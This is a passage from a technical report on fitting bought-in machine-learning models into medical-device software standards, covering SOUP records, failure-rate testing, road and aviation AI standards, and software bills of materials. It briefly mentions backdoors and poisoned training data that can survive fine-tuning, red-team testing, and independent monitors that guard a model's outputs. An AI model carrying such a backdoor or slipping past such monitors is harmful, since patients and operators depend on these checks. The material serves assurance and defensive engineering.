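These clauses are a small part of the standard, but Stirbu and colleagues warn that meeting them can take considerable resources. Integrators often also have to judge how mature the developer's engineering is, look for security threats and check the licence.

### The proposal to extend SOUP to models

Stirbu and colleagues made an early case for treating third-party models as software of unknown provenance. IEC 62304 defines a software item to include control data as well as code, and weights fit that description reasonably well. This mostly resolves the possible objection that a file of weights is not software.

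Under the proposal, the integrator lists the model as an item in the device's software architecture. It then carries out the planned integration and risk work and checks whether the model brings new security threats. The proposal also requires documentation from the model's developer on at least three subjects, which the paper takes from a Deloitte report on the risks of algorithms:

- The input data, where the training examples may be biased or differ from what the device will see in use.
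- The design of the algorithm, where developers may have worked carelessly or left openings for manipulation.
- The output, which users may misread or use for the wrong purpose.

The documentation requirement is the proposal's weak point. Software usually counts as SOUP because its developer never took on any duties towards the device, and the proposal gives the integrator no means of obtaining the documents. The requirement works if the supplier is a specialist firm that wants the sale, but if a university group put the model online and stopped working on it, the integrator has only the original clauses to rely on. The proposal also comes from a short position paper that reports no trial on a real device, and two of its four authors work at software firms.

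The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats a note from IEC 62304 that a device's software system cannot itself count as SOUP. A firm that puts a simple user interface in front of someone else's model therefore cannot avoid the standard's development requirements by calling the whole product SOUP.

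### A model with no specification for the task

Clause 5.3.3 is easy to apply to a library, because the integrator can compare its needs with what the developer promises. The developer of a general-purpose model promises nothing about the integrator's task. St John Lynch and colleagues describe how medical imaging developers commonly start by downloading the weights of ResNet-50, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, and replacing its final layers. The publisher may report how well the network distinguishes cats from dogs, but that provides very little evidence of how well it will perform on lung images.

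The integrator can still write its own requirements, such as the share of collapsed lungs the device must find. It should do so before it tries any candidate models, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria, as ISO (2026) warns in the final draft of its guidance on machine learning. But these requirements describe the model after fine-tuning. The only requirement for the downloaded file is that it be a good enough starting point, which the integrator checks by fine-tuning it and measuring the result.

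Choosing a model from a closer field does not remove the problem. St John Lynch and colleagues cite a Swedish team that wanted to find harmful drug reactions in patient records. The team started from a language model already adapted to Swedish clinical notes, and still needed considerable fine-tuning and extra labelling to reach an F1 score of about 0.8. The F1 score combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

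Here P is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and R is the share of real cases it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

Clause 5.3.4 is easier to meet, because publishers usually state what hardware and libraries a model needs. For an image model, the integrator should also record the input format. Many models trained on photographs expect small colour images, while chest X-rays are large and grey. Shrinking an X-ray to fit could blur the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

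The integration tests under clause 5.1.5 also carry over. Stirbu and colleagues suggest running a validation data set through the integrated model, if the developer supplies one. For the image model, the integrator would run the publisher's test photographs through it before any fine-tuning and check that the accuracy matches the published figure. A mismatch might mean that the device's software passes the colours in the wrong order. A match shows that the integrator connected the model correctly, but it provides no evidence of how the model performs on X-rays.

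### No list of known anomalies

Publishers of pre-trained models rarely issue a list of anomalies, and it is unclear what such a list would contain. A wrong sum from an arithmetic library is a bug, but an image model that misses one collapsed lung in twenty may be working as well as its tests predicted. A model's errors would count as an anomaly only if they followed a pattern, such as missing most collapsed lungs on films from one make of X-ray machine. Finding such patterns requires checking the right kind of images, and the publisher of a model trained on photographs has no reason to check X-rays.

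Clause 7.1.3 requires the integrator to evaluate the supplier's published anomaly list. If there is no list, the integrator can write "none published" and has arguably complied. The main danger of the SOUP label for models is that the record looks complete even though nobody may ever have searched for faults.

An integrator that takes the clause seriously can use other sources. Model cards often list limitations, and researchers who have fine-tuned the same model may have published its failures. Some large publishers run red-team exercises, in which a team tries to make the model misbehave. St John Lynch and colleagues recommend reviewing the results before choosing a model. The best source is the integrator's own list of errors on X-rays, grouped by patient, machine and hospital.

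The clauses on changes are similarly hard to apply. An integrator can compare two versions of a library and may find that they differ only in a function the device never calls. Retraining a model, however, can change nearly all of its weights at once, and a comparison then gives millions of small differences without showing which patients they affect. The integrator should therefore treat each new version of a model as a new item and repeat the whole evaluation.

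### Fine-tuning makes the model partly home-made

SOUP is something the integrator did not develop. Fine-tuning blurs that line, because the weights in the finished device come from two parties:

w = w₀ + Δ

Here w₀ is the weights the integrator downloaded and Δ is the change made by its own training. How much the integrator changes depends on the method. Suppose the image model is a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. The integrator can freeze almost all of them and replace only the final layer with one that gives a single answer, collapsed lung or not. The new layer has 2,049 numbers, less than 0.01% of the model. Alternatively, the integrator can train every weight, which leaves almost none of the downloaded values unchanged.

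IEC 62304 has no category for a model that combines a downloaded file with the integrator's own fine-tuning. If the integrator treats the fine-tuned model as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), it avoids the detailed design and unit testing that the standard requires for its own class C software, even though it chose the data and ran the training. If it treats the model as its own work, it has to produce a detailed design for weights learned mostly from someone else's photographs. A sensible solution is to keep one record for the downloaded file as SOUP and another for the fine-tuning as the integrator's own development, with its own data, settings and tests.

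Keeping two records also separates the evidence for w₀ from the evidence for w. St John Lynch and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at its earlier task as it learns a new one. The publisher's test results for w₀ may therefore no longer hold for w. Faults and backdoors in w₀, however, can survive fine-tuning.

### Training tools that never reach the device

IEC 62304 applies to software that is a medical device or part of one. The training framework and the programs that clean, label and prepare the training films stay at the integrator's offices, so on this reading they are not SOUP, and no clause requires the integrator to evaluate their published anomalies.

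This is a serious gap for a trained model because a fault in these tools can become part of the weights. For example, developers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a chest X-ray moves a collapsed lung to the other side. If a tool mirrors the X-ray without changing the label "left" to "right", the model learns to confuse the two sides, and nothing in the shipped software will look wrong.

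The standard covers part of this by requiring the integrator to put development tools and settings that could affect the device's software under version control, as it would a compiler. The integrator can then find out later which version of the mirroring tool it used, but not whether the tool worked correctly. It should therefore evaluate the training tools as if they were SOUP. Stirbu and colleagues want the integrator to put the data and training experiments under version control too, and observed in 2021 that medical regulations did not yet cover them.

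### The Dundalk and Brainlab risk table

St John Lynch and colleagues accept that a pre-trained model is software of unknown provenance (SOUP) but call it a special kind that needs extra guidance. They cite the quiz at the Boston conference as evidence that industry is confused.

The quiz supports the claim that some specialists do not think of SOUP first, but it cannot show how common that is. Of the 44 participants, 34% (15 people) chose SOUP and 43% (19 people) chose "AI component". Even in a random sample of this size, each figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, and the audience of one cybersecurity conference is not a random sample. The printed answers to the question add up to only 97%. The choices also overlapped. The 14% who chose "integrated software item" were not necessarily wrong, because under IEC 62304 a SOUP item is a software item that the integrator builds in.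 The paper also does not establish whether the people who chose SOUP were the ones using such models.

The paper's table of risks is more useful to an integrator:

| Risk | Examples | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | Poisoned data, backdoors, stolen models, leaked patient data | Assess the model before choosing it; control versions; monitor it in use |
| Bias and inequity | Unrepresentative data, poor labelling, unsuitable measures | Understand the source of the training data; rebalance the data |
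| Transparency | Missing details about the pre-training | Obtain documentation for assessment and maintenance |
| Performance | Poor results on new patients, decline over time | Refine the model and evaluate how well it generalizes |
| Technical suitability | A design or data that does not fit the use | Examine layers, settings, data and sample size |

The table lists topics for a risk analysis but cannot replace one, because it does not rate how likely or severe each risk is. The responses to bias, transparency and technical suitability depend on information that the publisher holds, so an integrator that downloaded the image model can act fully on only the other two risks.

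### The checklist and the Chinese standard

The paper's checklist has about fifty entries, which include tests as well as questions about the supplier's documentation. The integrator should test the model on films with heavy noise, films that are hard to classify, and inputs that should never occur, to see whether it gives confident answers to nonsense. The integrator should also combine patients from different subgroups and check that the model does not perform markedly worse for any subgroup.

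Some checklist entries cover choices that a SOUP record would never include. One is the loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. A publisher may have used a formula that works for photographs in which the object fills the frame. If the task is to outline a small lesion, a model trained with that formula can miss the lesion and still have a low error, so the checklist suggests a different formula.

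The researchers developed the checklist's questions from their own process for managing changes to AI. They compared the checklist with YY/T 1833.5-2024, a standard from China's medical device regulator, the NMPA. The checklist's comments mix the standard with the researchers' process, so a reader cannot always tell which of the two a requirement comes from.

The Chinese approach, as reflected in the checklist, has three parts. The provider first describes the model, including its structure, training data, original task and baseline performance. The provider then declares how the model performs on a set of quality characteristics and supplies evidence. Finally, the evaluator checks the declarations, largely by experiment.

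Two of the characteristics address the missing specification. Trainability is how well the model can improve with further training. To check it, the evaluator repeats the training with the provider's own examples and settings and records how the error falls. Transferability, which the evaluator also tests, is how well the model performs on a new medical task after fine-tuning. An integrator can use these terms to write a requirement for the downloaded file under clause 5.3.3, such as that the model must find a stated share of collapsed lungs after fine-tuning on a stated number of X-rays with stated settings.

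Other characteristics include robustness, efficiency and whether the same input gives the same output. The provider is only "encouraged" to declare resistance to deliberate attack. The checklist sets no acceptance thresholds, which is reasonable for a list meant to cover uses ranging from note-taking to cancer detection, but it leaves the integrator with the hardest decision, which is what results are acceptable.

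### How far newer guidance fills the gap

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes a model card in an appendix, as St John Lynch and colleagues point out. The card would help an integrator organise its answers to the agency's questions about a pre-trained model, but it does not explain what to do if the publisher never recorded the answers.

*ISO/TS 24971-2* (ISO, 2026), published in June, applies the ISO 14971 risk process to machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) highlights the specification's table of hazards, which links 15 kinds of problem, such as biased data or excessive trust in the device, to possible harms and controls. NSF also finds that the specification identifies concerns for manufacturers but rarely explains how to measure them. For example, it mentions sample sizes and limits for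 declining performance without developing them.

The specification does not apply to machine learning devices "employing large language models (LLM) or generative AI". Taken literally, this excludes the whole X-ray device because one component uses a language model to draft reports, even though the image model is the kind of classifier the specification was written for. NSF considers the boundary unclear and says manufacturers of mixed systems will have to draw it themselves and justify it in their risk files. The integrator could reasonably use the specification for the X-ray device's image model and analyse the language model separately.

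Even for the image model, an integrator may lack the knowledge needed to follow the guidance. In the final draft, ISO expects the risk team to know about the relevant parts of the product's life cycle, which can include general knowledge of the training data and awareness of its quality. A team can have this knowledge about X-rays it collected, but can hardly have it about photographs that a university group described in one paragraph.

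The IMDRF draft, dated 7 April 2026, deals most directly with bought-in models. For third-party general-purpose models, it recommends sound supplier management and established SOUP practice. It also makes recommendations that are not in the IEC 62304 clauses. Manufacturers should assess the supplier's credibility, the model's provenance, how long the model is likely to last, how often it changes and what support the supplier has promised. They should document known limitations and biases, and work out how gaps in the information could affect safety. For a model that generates text, they should also consider invented content and how much the output varies with the wording of the input.

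IMDRF thus supports the basic idea of Stirbu and colleagues, and its advice on information gaps is more realistic than demanding documents. But the short passage recommends fine-tuning to compensate for unrepresentative training data without discussing whether the fine-tuned model is still SOUP. The document also states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so an integrator cannot cite it as a rule that an auditor must accept.

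St John Lynch and colleagues found no standards project under way for pre-trained models in health care. The newer documents give an integrator better questions to ask, but the binding clauses still date from 2006 and 2015.

### A SOUP record for the image model

The integrator of the X-ray device can now fill in a record for the downloaded file. The entries below are invented, and some fields are ones the clauses don't require but are necessary for documenting a model.

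| Field | Entry | Can the integrator fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Title, manufacturer, designator (8.1.2) | Name of the weights file; the university group; date of download, as the group gives no version number | Partly |
| Role in the device | Starting point for fine-tuning; never used as downloaded | Yes |
| Required functions and performance (5.3.3) | After fine-tuning on the integrator's X-rays, must reach the detection and false-alarm rates set in advance | Yes |
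| Supplier's specification for this task | None; the model card covers photographs only | No |
| Hardware and software needed (5.3.4) | Inference library version, memory, image size, colour format | Yes |
| Integration test (5.1.5) | Accuracy on the publisher's test photographs matches the model card | Yes |
| Published anomalies (7.1.3) | None published; see the integrator's own list of errors | No |
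| Risks if the item fails (5.1.7) | Missed collapsed lung, false alarm, wrong side | Yes |
| Training data | One paragraph in the model card; sources, labelling and checks unknown | No |
| Development records | None available | No |
| Handling of changes (7.4.1 and 7.4.2) | Any new file counts as a new item and goes through the full evaluation | Yes |
| Supplier's support | No commitment; the integrator keeps its own copy | No |

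The fields that the integrator can fill in are mostly about its own plans and tests, and the gaps are about the model's past and the publisher's intentions. A record for the inference library would have few such gaps because its code, bug list and change history are public.

The integrator should leave the gaps visible and write next to each one what it will do instead. St John Lynch and colleagues advise testing for the worst case. For the training data, this means assuming that the group's collection may have included any X-ray ever published online, so the integrator should test the device only on films that hospitals have never released. The missing support is less urgent, because a file the integrator has stored will not change or disappear.

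The fine-tuned weights need a second record that covers the X-rays, labels, tools, settings and test results. This record should be complete, because the integrator did the fine-tuning itself.

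## What testing can show about a bought-in model

The SOUP record for the image model is missing evidence from the model's creator, so the integrator has to rely mainly on its own tests. Safety standards have long-established rules for how much testing is enough, but following them shows little about a trained model. The integrator needs statistics to learn most of the rest.

### Requirements traced to code

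To certify ordinary aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to code and test it. They also check how the software handles equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

The beginning and end of this chain still work for a model. The integrator can require the image model to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and then test whether it does. But the model lacks the code in between, where testers can see at what point the behaviour changes. In an infusion pump, one line of code compares the dose with a limit. A tester who tries doses just below, at and just above the limit can be fairly sure how the pump will handle all the others. No line of code in the image model separates a healthy lung from a collapsed one, so testers cannot tell how far a correct answer on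 one film applies to the next. The European Union's aviation safety agency likewise notes that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe learned behaviour (EASA, 2026).

### Structural coverage

Aviation rules require more structural coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

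Coverage measures how much of the program f the tests have run, and a single film can give full coverage of the image model. If the integrator replaced every weight in w with a random number, f would stay the same. The same tests would then give almost the same coverage report, although the model could no longer recognise anything.

Some researchers instead measure the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test. But a unit can respond strongly and still contribute to a wrong answer, so this measure doesn't show that the model is right either. Ordinary code coverage is still useful for the inference library, because an untested branch might handle an unusual image size.

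### Credit for service history

Several standards let an integrator use a component's past performance in place of some of the missing development evidence. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call this "proven in use", and DO-178C has a similar provision for aircraft software. The component must be essentially the same version, it must have worked under similar conditions, and someone must have recorded its failures reliably.

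All three conditions are hard to meet with a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning creates new weights, so even if thousands of firms have downloaded the original model, the version in the X-ray device has no service history. A hosted model may have changed since it built up its service history. Similar conditions are also harder to establish than for ordinary code, because a different make of X-ray machine can change the image in ways that people don't notice but that affect the model's output.

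A less obvious problem is that a supplier's failure records may be incomplete. Users notice when an operating system crashes, but when a model that prioritises X-rays misses a collapsed lung, the film stays where it was in the queue. The radiologist who finds the collapsed lung an hour later may not report that the model missed it. A supplier may therefore have received no complaints because its model is good or because its customers don't record the errors.

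### How many test cases are enough

Statistics can set a limit on a model's failure rate without anyone understanding how the model works. Suppose the model fails in a share p of all cases. It then passes one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The integrator chooses n so that this probability is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

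If the model then passes all n cases, the integrator can rule out a failure rate above p at 95% confidence. This means a model with a failure rate of p or higher would fail one or more of the cases at least 95% of the time.

For p = 0.001, or one failure in a thousand, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the integrator needs 2,995 cases. When p is small, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

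| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The test is hard to pass, even for a good model. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. The integrator can plan a larger test that allows for failures, and needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim with one failure. The integrator must choose the size of the test in advance, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

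Equipment that runs continuously needs a limit on dangerous failures per hour. If these failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in t hours is e^(−λt), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. For a limit of one per million hours, the integrator needs about three million hours. A single device would take 342 years. A thousand devices could do it in about four months, but if they were treating patients, any dangerous failures during the test could harm those patients.

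Recorded data speeds up testing, since a computer can process a year of X-rays in a day. Most of the work is then collecting the X-rays and having radiologists establish the right answers. Even so, testing cannot practically establish the rates of the rarest failures. Aviation authorities typically allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate would take three billion failure-free hours.

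### Independent and representative cases

The formula assumes that each case is a fresh draw from the cases the product will meet. In practice, many test cases are related. A hospital may X-ray the same patient ten times in a week, and a model that misses a collapsed lung on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday. A common correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of films per patient, and r is how strongly the results for one patient agree, from 0 to 1. With ten films from each of 300 patients and r = 0.5, the 3,000 films provide about as much information as 545 independent films.

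The cases must also match the failure that the integrator wants to rule out. Only films that show a collapsed lung can test whether the model misses one. If 1% of films do, the integrator would need about 300,000 ordinary films to collect 2,995 collapsed lungs. It can search the archives for positive films instead, but it must then check that they aren't mostly obvious cases, which the original radiologist described clearly in the report.

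An overall result can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose 60 of the 2,995 films showing collapsed lungs came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move. Even if the model found all 60, the integrator could only rule out a miss rate above about 5% for those patients. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1% in each of ten subgroups, the integrator would need about 30,000 positive films. Few integrators will have that many, so they should decide which subgroups face the greatest danger and collect films for those first.

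The calculation also does not cover inputs an attacker has chosen to make the model fail, because those inputs are not picked at random.

### Test data that the supplier has already used

Films that a model has trained on inflate its test results. If a third of the test films were in the training set and the model gets all of those right, its measured miss rate will be a third too low. In a test that allows no failures, the integrator should count only the unseen films. If 40% of a 2,995-film test set overlaps with the training set, only 1,797 films count. Passing the test can then rule out a failure rate of about 0.17%, whereas 2,995 unseen films could rule out 0.1%.

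Deleting exact duplicates from a public collection may still leave a smaller or brighter copy of the same film, or another film of the same patient. This is another reason to test the image model only on unpublished films, ideally ones that hospitals took after the creator released the weights.

Testing a hosted model creates a further problem because the integrator has to send the test cases to the supplier. The supplier could use them to train a later version unless the contract forbids it. The integrator should hold back some cases and use them only for important decisions.

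Integrators can spoil a test set themselves. If a team fine-tunes twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, it has partly selected for luck. The team should choose a version using one set of films, then test that version once on films the team has not used before.

### Safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

Road vehicles have the most developed published method for deciding what a model must be tested for. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a hardware fault that corrupts a calculation. It extends another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, for functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Missing a stop sign in fog would usually be a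 functional insufficiency.

The specification does not set an acceptable error rate. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to make every system safe enough. Each project must instead write an assurance argument, which links the claim that the AI system is safe to the evidence through smaller claims.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a paper from the British standards body BSI, shows how this works for a model that detects traffic signs. The engineers begin with the vehicle. They decide how many stop signs it may miss in 1,000 miles and work out the allowable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they then consider how many correct frames the vehicle needs, its maximum speed and its braking distance in bad conditions. This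 gives three safety requirements:

- The model must detect a stop sign in the right location in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the model must have a better than 99% chance per frame of not reporting one.
- The model must place a detected sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Whether these error rates are safe depends on the rest of the vehicle. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate could mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the vehicle is safe only if its decision software waits for several frames to agree. Missed signs also have to be judged over several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a 5% miss rate would make ten misses in a row almost impossible, but a branch in front of the sign can hide it in all ten.

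Engineers next turn the vehicle requirements into something they can measure on a model. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The model must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. A model could make up for missed signs with very few false alarms, so Hawkins requires a justification that 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements.

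The use case lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Ruling out a 5% miss rate for stop signs in every combination would take 59 stop-sign images per combination with no misses, or about 102,000 images in all. The whole dataset has about 52,000, covering 43 classes of sign. Some combinations cannot occur, but testers will still have to choose among the rest. In the use case, they concentrate on extreme conditions and on combinations that experts consider hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

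People who did not develop the model create the verification data, which protects against some of the selection effects described above. In the tests, the chosen model met the 0.90 requirement until artificial haze reached half of the maximum setting. The engineers report such a limit to the vehicle's designers, who can forbid automated driving in thicker fog. The strength of this result depends on how closely the artificial haze resembles real fog. The paper also does not give the size of the verification set or a confidence level for the score, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.90 might be due to chance.

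### Outside models and data in the stop-sign example

The example is useful to an integrator because it uses both an outside model and data from another country. The developers start from weights trained for an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the two vehicles meet sufficiently similar driving scenes, and has the developers record their choice of model and training method in a development log. This justifies the truck model as a starting point but provides no evidence about faults in the truck's training data, which the later tests have to find.

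The images come from German roads, although the vehicle will drive in Britain. The developers wrote five requirements for the data and checked the images against each:

| Data requirement | What the developers found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them | Confirmed similar performance and identical resolution |
| All signs occur on UK roads | Some signs are only German | Removed those images |
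| Boxes contain the whole sign, even if partly hidden | People draw the boxes and make mistakes | Trained the staff and checked random samples |
| Every type of sign appears equally often | Few signs warning of particular animals, too many speed limits | Merged the animal signs and dropped some speed limits |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Too few images with heavy rain | Added artificial images, some from generative AI |

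An integrator can apply these checks to outside data if it has the images. The developers of the stop-sign model had them, but the X-ray integrator has never seen the photographs used to train its image model, so it can check only its own fine-tuning films.

The example also shows how easily overlap can arise. The numbers of images and classes are close to those of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection that developers have used for years. If the truck's developers had trained on the same images, the 20% set aside for internal testing would not all be new to the model. The separate verification set would then matter even more, if its images came from elsewhere.

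ISO/PAS 8800 covers training tools better than IEC 62304 does. It has a full clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and other tools, so it covers a fault in the program that mirrors images. It covers hosted models less fully, because its scope includes a vehicle's interactions with AI outside the vehicle but not the development of that AI. A car maker would therefore have to show that the vehicle stays safe when a hosted model gives a wrong answer or none, and could use the specification only as a reference when judging how the supplier built the model.

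### Early experience with ISO/PAS 8800

Car makers have been slow to adopt the specification. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve safety engineers, researchers and other specialists about how companies use the specification. They then asked six more people to assess a set of aids for applying it.

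Some interviewees knew the specification, but their companies largely had no formal process for following it. The thesis gives two main reasons: no law requires companies to follow the specification, and a company that adopts it now may have to redo the work when ISO revises it. Participants also described a conflict between safety standards, which put requirements and analysis first, and software teams' practice of releasing small changes continuously. One said that programmers often write a function before anyone analyses its hazards. Another said of the older ISO 26262, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant."

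The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers chose participants for their expertise, two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden, and many participants knew the relevant concepts only in general terms. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts of their work and did not observe it. Even so, an integrator buying a model from a car industry supplier should ask to see the assurance argument rather than assume that the supplier follows ISO/PAS 8800.

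### Aviation standards for machine learning

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them under their oversight (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to each part of aviation.

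EASA is also extending its technical guidance to cover advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It published a new draft of its concept paper with these additions in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies earlier concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions.

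Industry is writing the detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, but it has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, the European standards body EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of the year. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without them.

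The aviation route will probably be the hardest for a downloaded model. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and suggests that authorities ask how the developer selected, labelled and protected the data. An integrator with excellent test results might still be unable to answer. This is stricter than the stop-sign example, where similarity between two driving tasks was enough to justify starting from outside weights. The stricter approach is justified because testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation requires, so more of the evidence has to come from how the model was made.

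### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC plans a separate technical specification for industrial plants, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on TR 5469, a report of the same title that ISO/IEC published in January 2024. Engineers are to use it with existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026.

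According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the requirements part covers using AI within a safety function, using AI to develop one, and using a conventional safety function to protect people from a system that contains AI. In the last case, for example, a model might adjust a chemical reactor's temperature to save energy while a separate, conventional system shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot.

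| Document | How it handles a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road) | A separate assurance argument for each project | Published in December 2024; voluntary |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (aviation) | General rules for AI that assists or cooperates with people | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Development and assurance of systems with machine learning | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
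| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (general industry) | AI inside safety functions, or conventional functions guarding AI | In preparation |

### Limiting what the model can do

Given these sample sizes, testing cannot justify giving a bought-in model sole control over a function where one error can kill. Some engineers conclude that such models have no place in dangerous products, but an integrator can still use one if the design makes its errors less harmful. The integrator can restrict the function, add an independent monitor and make weaker claims about the model's reliability.

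Restricting a model's function reduces the number of ways it can fail. A model that recommends a reactor temperature is safer if the control program accepts only values between 150 and 180 degrees. Restricting the inputs helps too. In the stop-sign example, software can check each image before it reaches the model, reject any that is too dark or noisy, and put the vehicle into a safe state.

A monitor reduces the amount of testing as well. Suppose an accident requires both a wrong answer from the model and a failure of the monitor to catch it:

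P(accident) = P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model has failed)

If the probability that the model fails and the probability that the monitor misses a failure are each at most 0.001, their product is at most one in a million. Testing that figure directly would take about three million cases without an error, while testing the two parts separately takes about 3,000 each, although the joint confidence drops to about 90%. The second probability is harder to establish because it concerns only cases in which the model has already failed, and these may be hard for the monitor too, especially if the monitor is another model. The best monitors use a different source of information, such as a temperature switch on the reactor, which works regardless of why the model chose a bad value.

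Monitoring works less well for perception models. A monitor that could reliably detect when an image model had missed a collapsed lung would itself have to find collapsed lungs, so the integrator could use it in place of the model. Many products rely on a person instead, but EASA warns that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. People tend to stop checking a model after seeing it give the right answer hundreds of times.

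The remaining option is to claim only what the tests support, as IEC 61508 already requires for conventional equipment. Engineers may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for a control system that was not designed as a safety system, however well it has performed. Separate safety functions have to provide any further risk reduction needed. The same rule would suit most bought-in models. Under a related approach from EASA, AI tools that organisations use in their work may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of their output.

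### Testing the X-ray device

Suppose the integrator decides in advance that the fine-tuned image model may miss at most 10% of collapsed lungs. The integrator collects 500 unpublished films that show a collapsed lung, one per patient, from hospitals that took no part in the training. The model misses 32, or 6.4%. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 9%, so the model passes.

The model did worse on the 60 of the 500 films that came from portable machines. It missed 9 of them, or 15%, and the true miss rate could be as high as one in four. Patients filmed on portable machines are also among the sickest. The integrator could collect more portable films and fine-tune the model again, but it can reduce the danger immediately by using ordinary software to put all portable films near the top of the radiologist's list, whatever the model finds. The software also sets a maximum waiting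 time for every other film, so that a missed collapsed lung cannot wait indefinitely.

The integrator controls the hosted language model's input, which makes the model easier to test. Suppose the device sends it only a finding's side (two options), size (four), position (five) and degree of certainty (three). The integrator can then test all 120 possible inputs. Language models may word the same finding differently each time, so the integrator requests 25 drafts for each input, or 3,000 in total. If no draft names the wrong side, the integrator can rule out an average error rate above 0.1% across the 120 inputs. For any single input, 25 drafts without this error rule out only a rate above about 11%, so the integrator has to keep the software check that compares the sides. The result applies only to the version of the model that the integrator tested.

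The safety file should state these claims with their limits: which patients, which machines, which version and what failure rate. The existing tests do not cover children, so the device should reject children's films until the integrator has tested it on them.

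## Listing models and datasets in a software bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) holds some of the same information as the image model's SOUP record, but in a fixed format that a computer can search. A person has to open and read the SOUP record. If a researcher announced that the university group's weights file contained a backdoor, a firm with forty products would need to know quickly which of them use the file, and searching forty sets of documents by hand would take a long time.

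Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a popular Java logging library, showed how hard it can be to find a vulnerable component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch was available after 16 days, but that a US review board thought the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer". Organisations first had to find the library, which was often several layers down inside other components.

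### What an SBOM entry contains

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies published the current international baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. It replaces a US list from 2021 and creates no new legal requirements. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component. The table shows these eight with an invented entry for the X-ray device's inference library.

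| Field | Meaning | Entry for the inference library |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What the producer calls the component | quickinfer |
| Producer | The organisation that created it | quickinfer project |
| Version | The producer's label for this release | 2.4.1 |
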